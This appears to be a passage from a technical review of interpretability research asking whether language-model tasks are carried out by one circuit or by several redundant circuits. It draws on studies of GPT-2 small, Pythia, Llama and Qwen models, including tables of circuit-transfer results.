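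Running the same search on a model with random weights would be a useful control, because such a model has no learned circuit to find. *Break It Down* (2023) includes this control for its own trained masks. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) found that a subnetwork search was less likely to learn the task itself than a small new network trained on the model's internal vectors. The search could still learn the task, however, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of random networks. Chen and colleagues vary the search's random starting point but report no test on an untrained model.

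Of the three explanations, then, their experiments test only the shared connections, and only indirectly.

### Why many subgraphs could give the same answer

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. Their Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis holds that a task has several faithful circuits with little overlap, because a large model contains so many possible subgraphs that some will have the same effect. For example, suppose six connections add 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 to the margin. The pairs 1 and 6, 2 and 5, and 3 and 4 share no connections, but each pair adds 7.

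Their theorem states that two circuits with little overlap will both give the full model's answers under these assumptions:

- Connections simply add their outputs to the residual stream, with no normalisation.
- Each connection has a roughly fixed effect on the logits for a given prompt, and these effects add up.
- The top answer leads by at least γ on every prompt, and each circuit's logits stay within γ/2 of the full model's.
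- The two circuits' connections have nearly the same total effect on every prompt.

The last assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion, so the paper supports it with a counting argument. If there are far more subgraphs of a given size than distinguishable effects, some subgraphs must have the same effect, and if enough of them do, two of those will have little overlap.

This argument works less well as the number of prompts grows, because the subgraphs have to match on all of them. The proof uses a simplified graph with one removable connection for each head and feedforward layer. GPT-2 small has 156 of these connections, so there are about 10^47 subgraphs. If we distinguish only ten possible effects per prompt, 47 prompts give more combinations of effects than there are subgraphs. The 32,500 connections in the experiments allow many more subgraphs, but the argument still needs to be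 checked against realistic numbers.

The counting argument also allows two subgraphs to match each other and both be wrong, so the theorem has to assume that the circuits stay close to the full model. This assumption and that of fixed effects are both doubtful when a sheaf leaves out 96% of the connections. The theorem explains how a task could have many circuits, but the experiments are better evidence that this happens in GPT-2 small.

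The margin also affects how unique a group appears. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of 12 neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from a question about who the main character is changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba".

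The full group reversed the model's preference in 28 cases across the three models. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse it too. This happened in 13 of 15 cases where the original margin was below 4, but in only 4 of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a new test.

These subsets are alternative ways to change an answer rather than to produce it. If disturbing either of two separate groups changes the answer, then the answer depended on both being undisturbed, which is closer to an AND than to an OR. Disturbing either group is more likely to change the answer when the margin is small, because a smaller disturbance is enough.

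### Coexisting circuits and backups

Chen and colleagues distinguish their sheaves from backups, which they describe as largely inactive until the main component fails. Coexisting circuits are all active in the intact model, and each can support the task alone. On this view, redundancy is part of how the model normally works and not just a response to damage.

The experiments do not show which kind of redundancy the sheaves represent. Running a sheaf alone requires setting about 96% of the connections to zero, which is far more damage than it takes to make a backup affect the output, so success there does not show that the sheaf does the same work in the intact model. Removing the whole sheaf does not show this either, because that also removes the shared connections. A better test would change the information carried by B's unshared connections while leaving the rest of the model intact,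 and then do the same for A. If each change affected the margin, both sheaves would contain connections that the model normally uses.

The contrast with known backups is also weaker than it sounds, because the eight documented backups in GPT-2 small are partly active even in the intact model.

### Different circuits, one mechanism

Two subgraphs with different connections may carry out the same computation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that in small networks, several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. The number of circuits may therefore differ from the number of mechanisms. The same components can also be selected for different tasks, as when one of Li and Subramani's methods selected identical components for Boolean logic and the "Mary and John" task in the Gemma 2 models.

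Bayat Makou and colleagues investigated this by varying the words in a fixed task. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model had to supply the target. The researchers made separate prompts from words in four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, and a control that mixed all four. For each of the five conditions, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

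The circuits seemed only slightly specialised by word frequency. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words had more connections. In all five models, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, but the difference was small. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 38.5% within a band and 36.6% between bands, so most of the variation between circuits occurred within bands.

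The researchers then tested whether connections found in only one condition had an effect specific to that condition. They added these connections to the ones found in all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points in the condition the connections came from and by 73.3 points in the others. Across the five models, the gain in the other conditions was 81–97% as large as the gain in the original condition.

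The strict intersection again understated how much the circuits had in common. In Pythia-1.4B, connections found in all five conditions recovered only 13.7% of the full circuits' accuracy. Adding those found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model except the smallest. The intersection of Chen and colleagues' 20 sheaves could likewise understate how much they share.

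Bayat Makou and colleagues also copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the answer switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. But the copying worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer, however the model found it. This weakens the evidence for a shared mechanism.

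To check that their methods could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue signalled that the model should copy from the prompt, and another that it should use a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% on average, and circuits for different rules by 21%. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The methods can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in a small model with a clear division between them.

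The researchers separate three reasons why circuits might differ:

- The search is unstable and selects different connections each time.
- Several minimal subgraphs can carry out the same function.
- The model has several independent pathways for the task.

The reported results directly support instability and the existence of multiple minimal subgraphs. They are also compatible with independent pathways, but showing that such pathways exist would require removing several circuits. Removing just one circuit left accuracy at 0.44% or less in all 75 cases, so what remained of the other circuits could not do the task on its own.

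These results do not settle whether sheaves A and B share a mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not penalise overlap, and their circuits had much more in common than the two sheaves do. A similar study of the sheaves would have to compare what they compute, not just their connections and accuracy.

### One task, several mechanisms

A single circuit can also combine several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing addition and entity binding tasks in one dataset. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes.

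They scored circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a scale where 1 matches the full model's margin and 0 matches a model with everything ablated.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed dataset scores at least as high as the separate ones, although it combines two different mechanisms. Of its connections, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 28% in both. A high score therefore does not show that a circuit has a single mechanism.

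To see whether this also happens within a task, Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the grammar, the complexity or the kind of words while keeping the relation between question and answer. They then tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another, allowing for random variation in the scores. The table shows the results for 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

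| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John" | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

The last task resembles the one Bayat Makou and colleagues used, and in both studies the circuits worked across variants. So copying a sequence may rely on one mechanism, even if other tasks rely on several.

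The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. When only one transferred, the circuit for the harder variant may have contained the one for the easier variant. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, a circuit found on questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Each circuit kept only the top 5% of connections, so a circuit may have failed to transfer because some needed connections narrowly missed the cutoff.

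Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts before looking for circuits, an approach they call data-driven circuit discovery. They estimate how much each connection matters on each prompt, cluster prompts with similar patterns, and find a separate circuit for each cluster. When they mixed prompts from different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task.

The method was less reliable within a task. It largely separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, but the resulting circuits clearly specialised in different variants in only four of them. Circuits from random groups did so in two. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. The researchers also had to specify the number of variants, because the method otherwise divided the prompts into too many clusters.
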